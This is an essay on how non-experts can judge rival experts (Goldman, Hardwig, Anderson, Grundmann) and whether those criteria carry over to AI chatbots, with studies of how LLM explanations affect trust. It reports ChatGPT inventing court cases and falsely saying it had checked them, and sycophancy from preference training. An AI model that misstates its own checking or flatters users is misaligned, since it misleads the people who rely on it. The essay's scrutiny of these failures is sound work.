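# How Non-Experts Can Judge Rival Experts, and Whether the Same Criteria Work for AI Chatbots

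## Choosing between experts whose claims one cannot check

People believe many things they could not check, from the age of the universe to the side effects of a drug, because someone who seemed to know told them. Philosophers call it testimony when one party tells another something that the hearer may believe because they were told it. Testimony from experts who disagree is a long-standing problem in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people come to know things through others. A person without training in the field cannot settle the dispute by looking at the evidence, and has to ask which expert is more likely to be right. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) named this the novice/2-expert problem and listed five kinds of evidence that such a person might use. People now put many of the same questions to AI chatbots, whose answers they are often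 no better able to check, which raises the question of whether the same kinds of evidence are useful there.

Suppose a person on a prescribed drug wants to know whether a certain supplement is safe to take with it. Chatbot A's answer is yes and chatbot B's is no, while a pharmacist says it depends on the dose. If the pharmacist is right, each chatbot's answer is wrong for some doses. The person cannot work out from the chemistry which of the three to believe.

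A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further on examples of good answers and ratings of answer quality. It builds its answer piece by piece from the user's question and instructions from its operator, the company that offers the service. Users usually do not see those instructions. Many chatbots can also search the web and use the pages they find.

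### Trust without a way to check

In Plato's early dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one (170d–e). Translators often render the Greek word at issue, *techne*, as "knowledge", though Goldman thinks "expertise" may be closer. Carlo Martini (2015), in *The Paradox Of Proof And Scientific Expertise*, describes the same problem as a paradox: how can someone who does not know a subject know who is an expert on it? His simplest example is a mathematical proof. The standards for a good proof are themselves mathematical, so a person who does not know them seems to have nothing else to go by.

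John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with how many of his own beliefs rested on other people's evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburetor needed rebuilding. He argued that such beliefs can be rational. In his view, a layperson has good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. This holds even if the layperson has not made the expert's inquiry and could not make it, or cannot assess or even understand the evidence. Otherwise, Hardwig argued, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

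Hardwig concluded from this that a rational layperson will usually defer to an expert even when the layperson's own objection still seems sound, because only people with the expert's training can judge whether the objection is any good. Exceptions include cases where the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig also granted that his account fails when experts disagree. Unless the layperson has some way of ranking them, he must either suspend belief or form one on a basis that is admittedly not rational. Hardwig called identifying the best experts an "excruciating practical problem" and gave the example of a patient who receives conflicting medical opinions, where his only firm advice was that the patient should not make the diagnosis himself.

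The word "blind" comes from Hardwig's later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), which first calls trust in experts "at least partially blind" and then simply blind. Goldman takes the word to imply that a layperson cannot be rationally justified in trusting an expert, and he disagrees. A novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but may still have reasons for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than the other's, and having those does not require a grasp of the subject. Hardwig's 1985 paper is closer to this view than the word "blind" suggests. His formula already requires reasons for trusting the expert, and he describes asking local physicians about the local cardiologists. But he offers little help in comparing two experts without asking a third.

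Other philosophers hold that a hearer needs no reasons about the speaker, at least to begin with. Tyler Burge (1993) defends an "Acceptance Principle", on which people have a right to accept whatever others present to them as true, provided they understand it and have no stronger reasons against it. This right does not rest on experience. Richard Foley (1994) similarly thinks it reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us when we have no special information that they are reliable. Goldman reads them as taking this view because nobody seems to have observed enough, as a child or as an adult, to infer from experience that testimony is generally reliable. He is not sure that this inference is impossible. A small child mostly hears people talk about things that the child can see them looking at, such as a cat or a toy under the piano, and might fairly conclude that speakers tend to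 know what they are talking about. He leaves the question open because the novice's problem does not depend on the answer.

The choice between rival experts does not depend on whether people have a default right to believe what they are told, because such a right is only a starting point, which evidence about the speaker can strengthen or cancel. If a stranger in the street states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, it matters whether the stranger is a professor of mathematics or a nine-year-old. A driver sitting in a parked car with his eyes shut may believe what someone beside the car tells him about the passing traffic, until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. When two speakers contradict each other, the hearer has the same right to believe each of them, but cannot be justified in believing both, since their statements cannot both be true. In the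 supplement case, the person has an equal right to believe chatbot A and chatbot B, supposing that the right extends to chatbots. Any reason to prefer one has to come from what the person can find out about the chatbots, or from what others say.

### Novices, experts and people with a reputation

Goldman defines a novice as someone who has no opinions in a field, or too little confidence in them to use them in judging a dispute between its experts. Scientists can judge one another by comparing a colleague's statements with their own beliefs about the subject, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration. They can then use the colleagues who pass to assess others. Novices have no beliefs they trust enough to make this comparison, and they lack the time, money or ability to learn the field before they must decide.

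A juror cannot check what two eyewitnesses say they saw, but can find out whether each was at the scene and how well each of them sees. The novice/2-expert problem is whether a novice can find comparable evidence about two experts that would justify trusting one more than the other. A solution does not have to justify accepting either expert's view outright, only leaning towards one.

Goldman defines experts in a field as people who have more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Since a person could meet that condition by being slightly less wrong than everyone else, he also requires experts to have a substantial body of true beliefs, though he admits the threshold is vague. They must also be able to use what they know to reach true answers to new questions. Experts in the strong sense have knowledge of both the field's main questions and the state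 of the evidence, including what prominent researchers make of it. Someone who knows the evidence and the literature thoroughly but is largely wrong on the main questions is an expert only in a weak sense.

A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not the belief is true. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts*, points to geniuses whose expertise goes unrecognised and to charlatans whom people wrongly believe to be experts. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2025) separate expertise and reputation less sharply. They argue that nobody has expert *authority* unless the non-expert public appraises them as an expert. Watson (2025) replied with three objections. For a novice who wants a true answer, however, reputation is useful only to the extent that it correlates with knowledge.

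Defining experts by the truth of their beliefs raises problems. Hardwig avoided doing so because even an expert often cannot say whose views are true, whereas one can often find out who has carried on a sustained inquiry into the matter. Grundmann objects instead that people who suspend judgement on nearly everything have few false beliefs but are not experts, while a working expert with many opinions may hold more false beliefs than people who never think about the subject. He also imagines Max, who knows no higher mathematics but can get an answer from a world-famous mathematician friend whenever he asks. Max can form true beliefs on almost any mathematical question, but he is not a mathematician. Grundmann therefore defines experts by the evidence they have and their skill in reasoning from it, provided that these make them competent enough.

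Requiring an expert to have a substantial body of truths and skill in answering new questions probably rules out the person who suspends judgement. It may not rule out Max, because Goldman lets an expert consult outside apparatus or data banks to reach an answer, and he does not say why a friend should not count among them. The same problem arises with any source that passes on what it has found elsewhere.

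### What a novice can check, and when

Novices can check some of what experts say. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. A statement may be esoteric because the novice does not know the vocabulary, but a novice may also understand a statement, such as that this supplement is safe with that drug, and still be unable to check it. Anyone who can read the label can check whether a chatbot's answer concerns the drug the person named, so that question is exoteric.

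Non-experts may later be able to check a statement that they cannot check now. Goldman's example is a prediction that people in Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in the year 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but people in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see for themselves. If someone repeatedly makes such predictions long before others can check them, and turns out to be right, a novice can infer that this person has some special way of knowing, without learning any astronomy. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner may have no idea what will fix it but can easily see that a repair worked.

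A person who feels well after a week on both the supplement and the drug has only weak evidence that the combination is safe, because the harm may be rare or slow to appear. They may therefore still be unable to check part of what they want to know long after they decide.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

These are the sources of evidence that Goldman thinks a novice might use. He does not claim that the list is complete.

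1. **Arguments.** Each expert may defend a view and criticise the rival's, and a novice who cannot check the premises can still observe how the exchange goes.
2. **Agreement.** Other people with a claim to expertise may side with one of the two.
3. **Appraisals.** Meta-experts, meaning people able to judge who is an expert in the field, may have rated the two, and degrees and professional licences record judgements of this kind.
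4. **Interests and biases.** One of the experts may have a reason to lie, or a stake or habit of mind that distorts an honest opinion.
5. **Past record.** The novice may be able to compare what each expert said before with what turned out to be true.

He suggests that the past record may be the best of the five, but concedes that a novice can only occasionally get it. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. He sums up the inquiry as "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

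### Longer lists

Elizabeth Anderson (2011) was more hopeful in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*. She thought that citizens can judge public policies that rest on technical science if they have a high school education and can navigate the web. Her criteria begin with an eight-step ranking of expertise. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree or with a professional degree in some distant applied field, scientists with doctorates outside the field, outside scientists whose skills bear on the question (such as a statistician judging the statistics), and scientists with doctorates in the field. The top three steps are active researchers, researchers whose findings others build on, and leaders of the field. The weight that people should give to testimony rises most steeply over these three. The ranking fits disputes among scientists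 better than it fits the supplement case, because it has no obvious step for a pharmacist who works in the field but does no research.

Her signs of dishonesty extend Goldman's fourth source. Besides conflicts of interest, they include earlier fraud (such as plagiarism or faked data), misleading use of statistics or quotations, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. She also tests whether experts answer to others who know the field, which Goldman's list only touches on. Experts fail this test if they evade peer review, promote theories that the public knows to be baseless, or keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it. In her example, a denier of evolution says that there are no transitional fossils, hears a palaeontologist describe the series that leads to modern whales, and then repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can still notice that the denier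 did not respond to the palaeontologist's evidence.

Anderson tested her criteria on climate change, using a simple web search and Wikipedia, and found them easy to apply. She advises laypeople to suspend judgement where experts have not reached a consensus. Her advice is close to Hardwig's, and the person with the supplement must still decide whether to take it.

Martini approaches the question through the law, where judges must decide which experts a court should hear. He uses "proxies" to mean the outward signs of an expertise that one cannot detect directly. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans had rejected credentials and past record as criteria, because people can have expertise without either, and had preferred experience in the field. Martini agrees with them about credentials and past record but doubts that experience can replace them, because experience is part of what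 expertise consists of and only someone who already knows the field can tell which experience is relevant. *Experts in science* (Martini 2014) had also described the problems that arise when people try to apply four principles of expertise, for example in science committees.

Unreliable sources can also show signs of expertise. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) reports the philosopher Michel Croce's classification of sources who attract misplaced trust. Some have no training in the field but communicate well and hold formal positions, occasionally in organisations they founded. Others had distinguished careers before they became unreliable, like Luc Montagnier, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2008 for the discovery of HIV and later supported homeopathy. Neil Levy goes further and objects to having non-experts apply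 such criteria at all.

Grundmann draws on Goldman, Anderson and a similar list that Martini published in 2020. He separates signs that count against a person from signs that count in their favour. Dishonesty, bias and vested interests count against a person, but their absence shows little, because many honest and impartial people know nothing about the subject. The favourable signs he considers are past record, skill in debate, success in teaching, reputation among experts, and selection by the institutions of science. Teaching and scientific selection are the new items. He gives teaching little weight because astrology and alchemy also had successful teachers, and because a layperson cannot tell whether the pupils gained knowledge or only thought they did.

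He trusts agreement among experts most, but thinks relying on it is circular, because a layperson must already know who the experts are to count how many agree. His solution is selection by science. A layperson can treat members of the scientific community as experts in a minimal sense, as long as nothing suggests that science has broken its own standards, for example through fraud or by shutting out rival positions. The layperson can then go by what most of them accept. The pharmacist in the supplement case has been through a roughly comparable selection process, through training and licensing, but neither chatbot has.

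## Whether a chatbot can count as an expert or a source of testimony

Goldman wrote about five kinds of evidence for judging human experts. Applying them to chatbots assumes that chatbots are sufficiently like human experts, which many philosophers deny. The orthodox view is that chatbots do not testify, even when their answers read like testimony. Some philosophers add that chatbots cannot be experts.

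### The case against chatbots as testifiers

Elizabeth Fricker, a philosopher who works on testimony, told the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group* (2023) that what people hear from Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT is "fake testimony". In her view, it has the effect its makers want because it mimics an intentional act of communication, but no such act takes place. Faria (2024), in *Can Conversational AIs Testify?*, sets out the orthodox argument that they cannot. Someone who testifies that something is so must believe it, intend to testify to it, and be a responsible agent. According to this argument, a chatbot fails these requirements, so people can learn from it only as they learn from a thermometer.

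Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that a source without beliefs can be neither sincere nor knowledgeable, because sincere speakers say what they believe and knowledge, on most accounts, requires belief. Magnus does not try to settle what belief is, but puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks chatbots have the relevant kind. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that if a machine cannot answer for its actions, it cannot answer for the quality of its statements either, and that those statements can justify a belief only where some person accepts responsibility for them.

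Ori Freiman agrees that existing theories of testimony leave out chatbots, and proposes a separate concept, "AI-testimony". Bell (2026) reports in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that Freiman defines AI-testimony as output that states a proposition or lets the hearer infer one, comes from an algorithm with no human directly involved, and strikes people much as human testimony does. Bell doubts that this definition is right. A professor might learn something about Soviet media from an essay that a student picked from several chatbot drafts, but the essay may not qualify because a person chose it. Bell's main complaint is that people cannot use a new concept, even a precise one, to decide which chatbot to believe.

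### What the missing features mean for a listener

A person who asks a chatbot about a supplement needs to know whether the chatbot's lack of belief, intention or responsibility makes its answer less likely to be true, or makes the truth of the answer harder to judge. They do not need to know whether the answer counts as "testimony".

Jennifer Lackey's example of Bertha, which the blogger Rodney retells, suggests that a listener can rely on a speaker who is not sincere. Bertha has a brain injury that makes her statements differ from her beliefs in a consistent way. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but says it is a deer, so anyone who takes her word for it will be right. Intention also seems unnecessary. Magnus readily believes an online shop's website when it lists an item as out of stock, although the message comes from a machine.

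Sincerity is still useful as evidence. If a friend is sincere and in a position to know, what she says is probably true, and people have some practice in judging whether she is both. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026), a master's thesis at Colorado State University, points out that listeners rely partly on tone, body language and how much a speaker seems to care. They may also remember that someone kept quiet on other occasions for lack of knowledge, which gives them more reason to trust that person when she does speak. A chatbot has no body language, and if it answers nearly every question, the fact that it has answered is very weak evidence that it knows.

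Responsibility matters in a similar way. A pharmacist who gives dangerous advice may lose their licence, so a customer has some reason to expect care. Bell lists this exposure to consequences among the human features that AI systems lack. But the company behind a chatbot can face consequences, and a user could in principle find out whether the company accepts liability for wrong answers without first deciding whether the chatbot is a moral agent. Sparrow and Flenady's condition that some person must accept responsibility also allows for this.

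### Whether a chatbot can be an expert

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that high accuracy does not make an AI system an expert, because expertise requires intellectual abilities and a relation to understanding that such systems lack. They think that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking can form a hybrid with it, and this hybrid can be an expert. On this view, people should ask whether to trust, for example, the doctor who uses the system, not the system alone.

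Grundmann denies that experts need understanding. His example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who could find correct solutions to complex problems without proofs. Grundmann thinks Ramanujan was still an expert, and that people who knew less mathematics should have deferred to him because he was so reliable. Grundmann's definition requires only evidence, skill in reasoning from it and enough competence. The competence has to meet an absolute standard, which rules out Franz Gall, who judged personality from the shape of the skull. Gall may have known more about skulls than anyone else, but nobody can judge personality competently that way.

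DuVall argues that a language model can meet all three conditions in some fields. The most doubtful condition is reasoning, because a chatbot that only repeats what it has read would be like Max, who gets all his mathematics from a friend. DuVall replies that a model can also work out what follows from an assumption it has never seen stated as fact. For example, lead melts at about 327.5 degrees Celsius, but if a user asks a chatbot to suppose that it melts at 100 degrees, the chatbot will list consequences for metallurgy. This answers the objection only when the chatbot does reason. The same chatbot may draw a conclusion from chemistry in one answer and copy it from a web page in the next, and a novice may not be able to tell which it has done.

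Magnus thinks that no chatbot could be an authority, because a language model has only a map of what people say, with no separate connection to the things they are talking about. If a model learned chess from everything written about the game, it might play decently for a while and then make an illegal move or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. Magnus considers an apparent counterexample, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on records of the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. He replies that this model saw only games, whereas a chatbot has also been trained on the history of Othello and commentary on Shakespeare's play, any of which may cause errors. But the experiment shows that a model can learn something about the state of a game from notation alone. How often other material causes a chatbot to make errors would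 have to be tested, and the answer may differ by subject.

Other philosophers ask less of an authority than Grundmann asks of an expert. For Rico Hauswald, an epistemic authority is anything that gives a person strong enough indications of the truth that they should believe accordingly, which includes some AI systems. Bell objects that this definition also includes tree rings, which reliably indicate a tree's age. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend comparing AI to human experts against recent criticism from Boisseau. In their view, the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that AI is an expert, and something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Someone who only wants a true answer could accept even tree rings as an authority, since they need only a reliable source that they can recognise as reliable.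 Recognising reliability is hard, a difficulty Hauswald calls the "subject/2-AI problem", in which a person must decide which of two AI systems to trust in a field they do not know.

### Bell's proposal: reason as if the chatbot were a testifier

Bell suggests leaving the concepts unchanged and answering questions about AI systems by treating them as if they were human testifiers, unless a relevant difference is obvious from the start. This does not require believing that a chatbot has intentions. The human testifier serves as a model in the scientific sense, a familiar system that people study to learn about a less familiar one.

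The method takes its rules from the philosopher Mary Hesse's work on analogy, with small changes. A conclusion about human experts carries over to AI under three conditions:

1. The two share observable features, such as a past record.
2. In the human case, those features cause or justify the property of interest, such as being the better source to rely on.
3. No known difference in the AI would break the link between the features and that property.

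Bell illustrates the method with Amber Ross's work on opaque AI systems, whose workings people cannot follow. Ross adapted Hardwig's account of when laypeople may defer to experts. One of Hardwig's conditions is that the layperson has not made the expert's inquiry. A literal translation would permit deference to an opaque system whenever no person or transparent system had done the task, even if anyone could easily do it. Ross's version depends instead on whether people or transparent systems have done the task on the scale at which the opaque system will do it. When a translation fails like this, Bell advises returning to the human case, looking for what the translation left out, and trying again.

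Bell thinks that the subject/2-AI problem passes the test. Consensus, past record and signs of bias help a novice choose between human experts because they bear on who is likely to be right, and Bell sees nothing in the differences between people and AI systems that would change this. This conclusion seems premature. The differences Bell lists include that AI systems can be hacked and that developers train them with human feedback. Such training could teach a chatbot to please its users, and Bell mentions that sycophancy affects whether people are justified in relying on its answers. A person's past record is informative partly because people seldom change overnight, whereas a company can alter a chatbot between conversations. Bell also concedes that the method is not designed for questions that depend on a system's internal make-up, such as what a language model must be like for its answers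 to justify belief. The analogy is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the third condition needs checking separately for each of Goldman's kinds of evidence.

### A score of eight out of eleven

DuVall checked language models against eleven criteria from Goldman, Martini and Grundmann, and concluded that a model can "in principle" meet eight of them.

| Criterion | What it asks of an expert | DuVall's verdict on language models |
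|---|---|---|
| Dialectical competence | Answers objections well | Not a useful sign, since a model can always produce a reply |
| Proportionality | Agrees with most of the field | Met, since models tend to follow the consensus in their training text |
| Meta-approval | Has the approval of other experts | Met, since experts can check and approve a model's answers |
| Unbiasedness | Has no distorting interest or bias | Not met, since models take on biases from human text |
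| Track record | Has been right before | Met |
| Teaching competence | Can bring a beginner to knowledge | Met |
| Scientific selection | Belongs to the scientific community | Not granted, on the assumption that models cannot be members |
| Pertinence | Avoids or qualifies claims outside the field | Met, since models can flag the limits of their training |
| Meta-knowledge | Knows the gaps in their own knowledge | Met, for the same reason |
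| Consistency | Does not contradict themselves | Met, with the right settings |
| Discrimination ability | Can tell similar cases apart | Met, with medical diagnosis as the example |

The score applies to language models in general. DuVall chose this approach because any verdict on a current model would soon be out of date. But chatbots A and B therefore both score eight, so the score doesn't help the person with the supplement choose between them. DuVall also says that users must check each model in each field, since a model may be an expert in organic chemistry but not in algebra.

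An expert could in principle check and approve a chatbot's answers about drug interactions, but this helps a user only if an expert has done so and the user can find the result. DuVall defines credibility as an outsider's perception that a source is trustworthy, so by this definition a merit that no user can perceive does not make a chatbot credible. DuVall also sets a low bar, counting an expert who meets even one criterion as minimally credible.

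Some of the eight verdicts rest on thin evidence. For pertinence and meta-knowledge, DuVall cites OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which has a known training cut-off, searches the web for later events and links to what it finds. But recognizing that a question concerns last week is much easier than recognizing a gap in one's knowledge of pharmacology. Elsewhere DuVall criticizes language models for always giving an answer, which is hard to reconcile with crediting them for knowing their limits. The verdict on consistency depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Ordinary chat apps seldom let users change it, and at a low temperature a chatbot may give the same wrong answer every time.

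DuVall's thesis also concludes that language models cannot be credible as ordinary testifiers, which seems to conflict with its conclusion that they can be credible experts. It reaches this conclusion whether a listener needs positive reasons to trust a speaker, may trust by default, or must meet a mixture of conditions. Lackey holds the mixed view, which requires a setting where reliable testimony is normal. For example, a visitor who happens to ask the only honest man in a town of liars gets a true answer by luck. DuVall thinks chatbot users are in a similar position, citing studies from 2023 to 2025 that found models unreliable on many topics. But error rates differ between models and change with each new one, so they cannot support a permanent conclusion about language models in general.

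DuVall suggests that the two verdicts differ because tests of expertise are based on results, while theories of testimony also take into account how a speaker arrived at a belief. If two laboratories publish equally accurate findings, but one does careful research and the other consults a toy that gives random answers, people should trust the first more, partly because careful research gives them reason to expect its next finding to be accurate too. A chatbot user who knows only that past answers were right has less reason to trust its answer to a new kind of question.

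### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether someone with good grounds to regard an AI system as an authority should let its answer replace their own reasons or treat it as one reason among them. The first option is called preemptionism, and the main argument for it is arithmetical. Suppose a chatbot is right on nine yes-or-no questions in ten, a person is right on six in ten, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 42 questions in every hundred, and the chatbot will be right on 36 of those. Unless the person can tell which six they got right, siding with their own opinion will usually make them less accurate.

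Grundmann supports this kind of deference to human experts. He holds that once a layperson recognises that an expert has considered more of the evidence and reasons from it better, the layperson's own reasons should no longer count. But the expert may not have considered everything. If the person with the supplement has kidney disease and has not mentioned it, the chatbot's general accuracy may be a poor guide to whether its answer is right for them.

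Lange argues that preemptionism is riskier with AI than with human authorities. Users may assume that such an accurate system has already allowed for whatever they know. Systems that also shape what people read can make their own errors harder to notice. And when a system gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who drops their own reasoning in its favour has nothing to put in its place. Lange therefore prefers to treat the answer as a weighty reason alongside the user's own. The user should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

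- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user defers. In practice this is closer to preemptionism than it first appears, because a novice with no special information will normally do what the system recommends. The fourth condition is the most useful to a novice, who may know little pharmacology but knows their own medical history and can ask again with that history included. The third fits the supplement case exactly if the sources are comparably reliable, but it is only a reason to stop deferring, and the person still doesn't know whom to follow. Lange sets aside how to identify an authority, and expects that few current AI systems will easily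 qualify as one. Clinically validated systems for narrow medical imaging tasks come closest.

### Which sources are in the contest

Besides the subject/2-AI problem, a chatbot user may face a disagreement between a chatbot and a human expert, where the evidence on each side is of a different kind. A pharmacist has a licence and something to lose, while a chatbot may have a score on a test of medical questions, and a novice has no common scale for comparing them. The two sources may not be separate, since the pharmacist may have consulted a chatbot before answering. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine would then ask how well the pharmacist had used it.

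A person may also ask one chatbot the same question twice and get two answers. Goldman did not have this case in mind, and much of his list does not help with it, because appraisals, interests and past record are facts about the source, which is the same for both answers. The person can still compare the arguments in the two answers, or see which one other sources support. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the chatbot is unreliable on this question. If they match, the person learns much less. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. As Magnus recounts, one of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked and that they were in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting.

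All of this assumes that a user can tell one source from another. Magnus describes chatbots as moving targets. What is true of ChatGPT may not be true of Google's Gemini, and the company behind either one can adjust it between major updates without users noticing. When a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have ridiculed, it may have improved in general, or the company may have fixed only that answer. A chatbot's answers also depend on the topic, the wording of the question and the earlier conversation, which, as DuVall explains, most chatbots feed back into the model with each new question. The operator's hidden instructions and any web pages the chatbot finds can also change its answers. An article in *Communications of the ACM* raises the possibility that the real testifier is the whole group of people who wrote the text the chatbot draws on.

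What counts as one source may depend on the kind of evidence a person is using. Commercial interests belong mainly to the company that built the model and the operator that offers it, so they may be the same across many versions. A track record belongs to a particular version working under particular conditions, and becomes less informative as those conditions change. An argument belongs to a single answer. Chatbots A and B could even be the same model under two operators' instructions, and a user who saw only the product names would not know.

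## Judging by the arguments each side gives

Novices often don't see the arguments behind two human experts' views. The full case for a view may appear only at a conference or in a journal, and a newspaper may report little more than the conclusions. Chatbots usually explain their answers unprompted and will keep explaining for as long as the user asks. Someone who asks chatbots A and B the supplement question can therefore soon compare their arguments, even without knowing which company or model version produced either one.

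### Direct and indirect justification

Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a hearer in believing its conclusion. In direct argumentative justification, the hearer becomes justified in believing both the premises and that they strongly support the conclusion, and accepts the conclusion on that basis. Suppose chatbot A argues that a supplement won't react with a drug because only potassium could react with the drug and the supplement contains none. A novice can check the label for potassium, but whether anything else could react with the drug is an esoteric matter. Chatbot B may deny that premise, or say that it only weakly supports the conclusion, and a novice is badly placed to judge either dispute.

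In indirect argumentative justification, the hearer uses the exchange as evidence about the speakers. Whenever one expert offers evidence, her opponent presents what looks like a rebuttal, but she never manages to rebut the evidence he offers. A novice cannot tell whether his rebuttals are correct, but can see which points have gone unanswered. Goldman calls the opponent's position dialectical superiority, and thinks it a reasonable though inconclusive sign of greater expertise. The reasoning is an inference to the best explanation, which goes from something a person observes to whatever would best account for it:

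1. One expert rebuts the other's evidence, while his own evidence goes unrebutted.
2. The best explanation is that he knows more about the question, or has better methods for using what he knows.
3. People with greater expertise are more likely to be right, so his conclusion is probably the true one.

A quick, smooth answer to an objection may also be informative, because the expert may have met the objection before and thought it through. Goldman considers this much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites Scott Brewer, who warned in 1998 that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide for non-experts where there is a lucrative market for it. Such a market existed in the days of the sophists, the paid teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece, and exists today in legal systems where opposing parties each present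 their own case.

### Why a ready reply says little about a chatbot

The step from performance to expertise works only if expertise is hard to imitate. In terms of probability, the strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(strong performance | expert) / P(strong performance | not an expert).

A novice who starts with even odds that a speaker is an expert should raise them to four to one if an expert is four times as likely as a non-expert to perform this well. If both are equally likely to perform this well, the odds should stay even.

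For human speakers the ratio is usually above one. To explain why, Magnus uses Collins and Evans's distinction between being fluent in a field's language and being able to contribute to the field. People can be fluent without being able to contribute, but someone who learns to write like a physicist usually learns some physics along the way, so the style is some evidence of knowledge. A language model learns to imitate what people have written, so it can write like a physicist whether or not the content is right. Magnus concludes that a plausible style is no reason to trust a chatbot.

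DuVall similarly argues that a human expert will probably not offer a rebuttal she could not stand behind, whereas a language model can find some rebuttal to almost any objection. DuVall imagines a supposed expert who always answers at once and is always wrong. Someone who judged experts by counting unanswered objections would rate this one as highly as a real one. A user who objects to chatbot A's answer therefore learns little from getting a rebuttal. If the chatbot gives way instead, the reason may be sycophancy.

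Inferring that a claim is true from the speaker's expertise can also fail. The inference assumes that experts argue for what their knowledge supports, but a chatbot will often argue for whatever position its instructions name. The more information it can draw on, the better it may argue for a false position. Lawyers can do this too, but jurors know they are lawyers, whereas chatbot users usually cannot see the operator's instructions.

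Chatbots' arguments could still help novices if right answers come with better arguments on average and people notice the difference. Several research groups have tested this.

### Explanations of right and wrong answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Most participants lacked specialised knowledge of the subjects. The researchers measured how often a participant would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.6. The models' own probabilities for their answers, which chatbot users do not normally see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The explanations evidently did not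 convey much of the information in those probabilities about which answers were likely to be wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34 words, while a third version gave only the model's level of confidence. People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The models were old, and the researchers had chosen questions that the models answered correctly only about half to two-thirds of the time. Still, the effect of length depends on readers at least as much as on models.

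*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment comparing several kinds of explanation. The participants were high school graduates who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems, which came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, another also saw an argument that each answer was right, and a third saw arguments for and against each answer. A fourth saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generated before answering, and the fifth saw a summary of that trace.

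| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| The full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |

The rates for wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns, since half of the answers were wrong. An argument for an answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, but the increase was larger when it was right. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the full trace produced the same share of correct judgements, and with about 200 judgements per group, differences of a few points may be due to chance. People who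 saw the two-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones than people who saw the trace, which is a good trade-off for someone deciding whether a drug combination is safe.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations seemed to make people rely more on an AI's predictions on average, without making their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the prediction already relied on it more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

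In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's explanations help a reader judge its answers. They sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a rater who saw only the answer judged it correctly. The score is the average, across the four groups, of how often a rater who also sees the explanation judges correctly. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the model is. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because raters misjudged their wrong answers.

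Training on people's preferences may be part of the reason. Before one small model had this training, raters who saw its explanations caught 72% of the wrong arithmetic answers they had missed when they saw the answer alone. After the training, the figure was 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes every explanation more fluent, which removes signs that an answer is wrong. If so, chatbots, like human experts, are rewarded for their demeanour, because developers reward whatever readers like.

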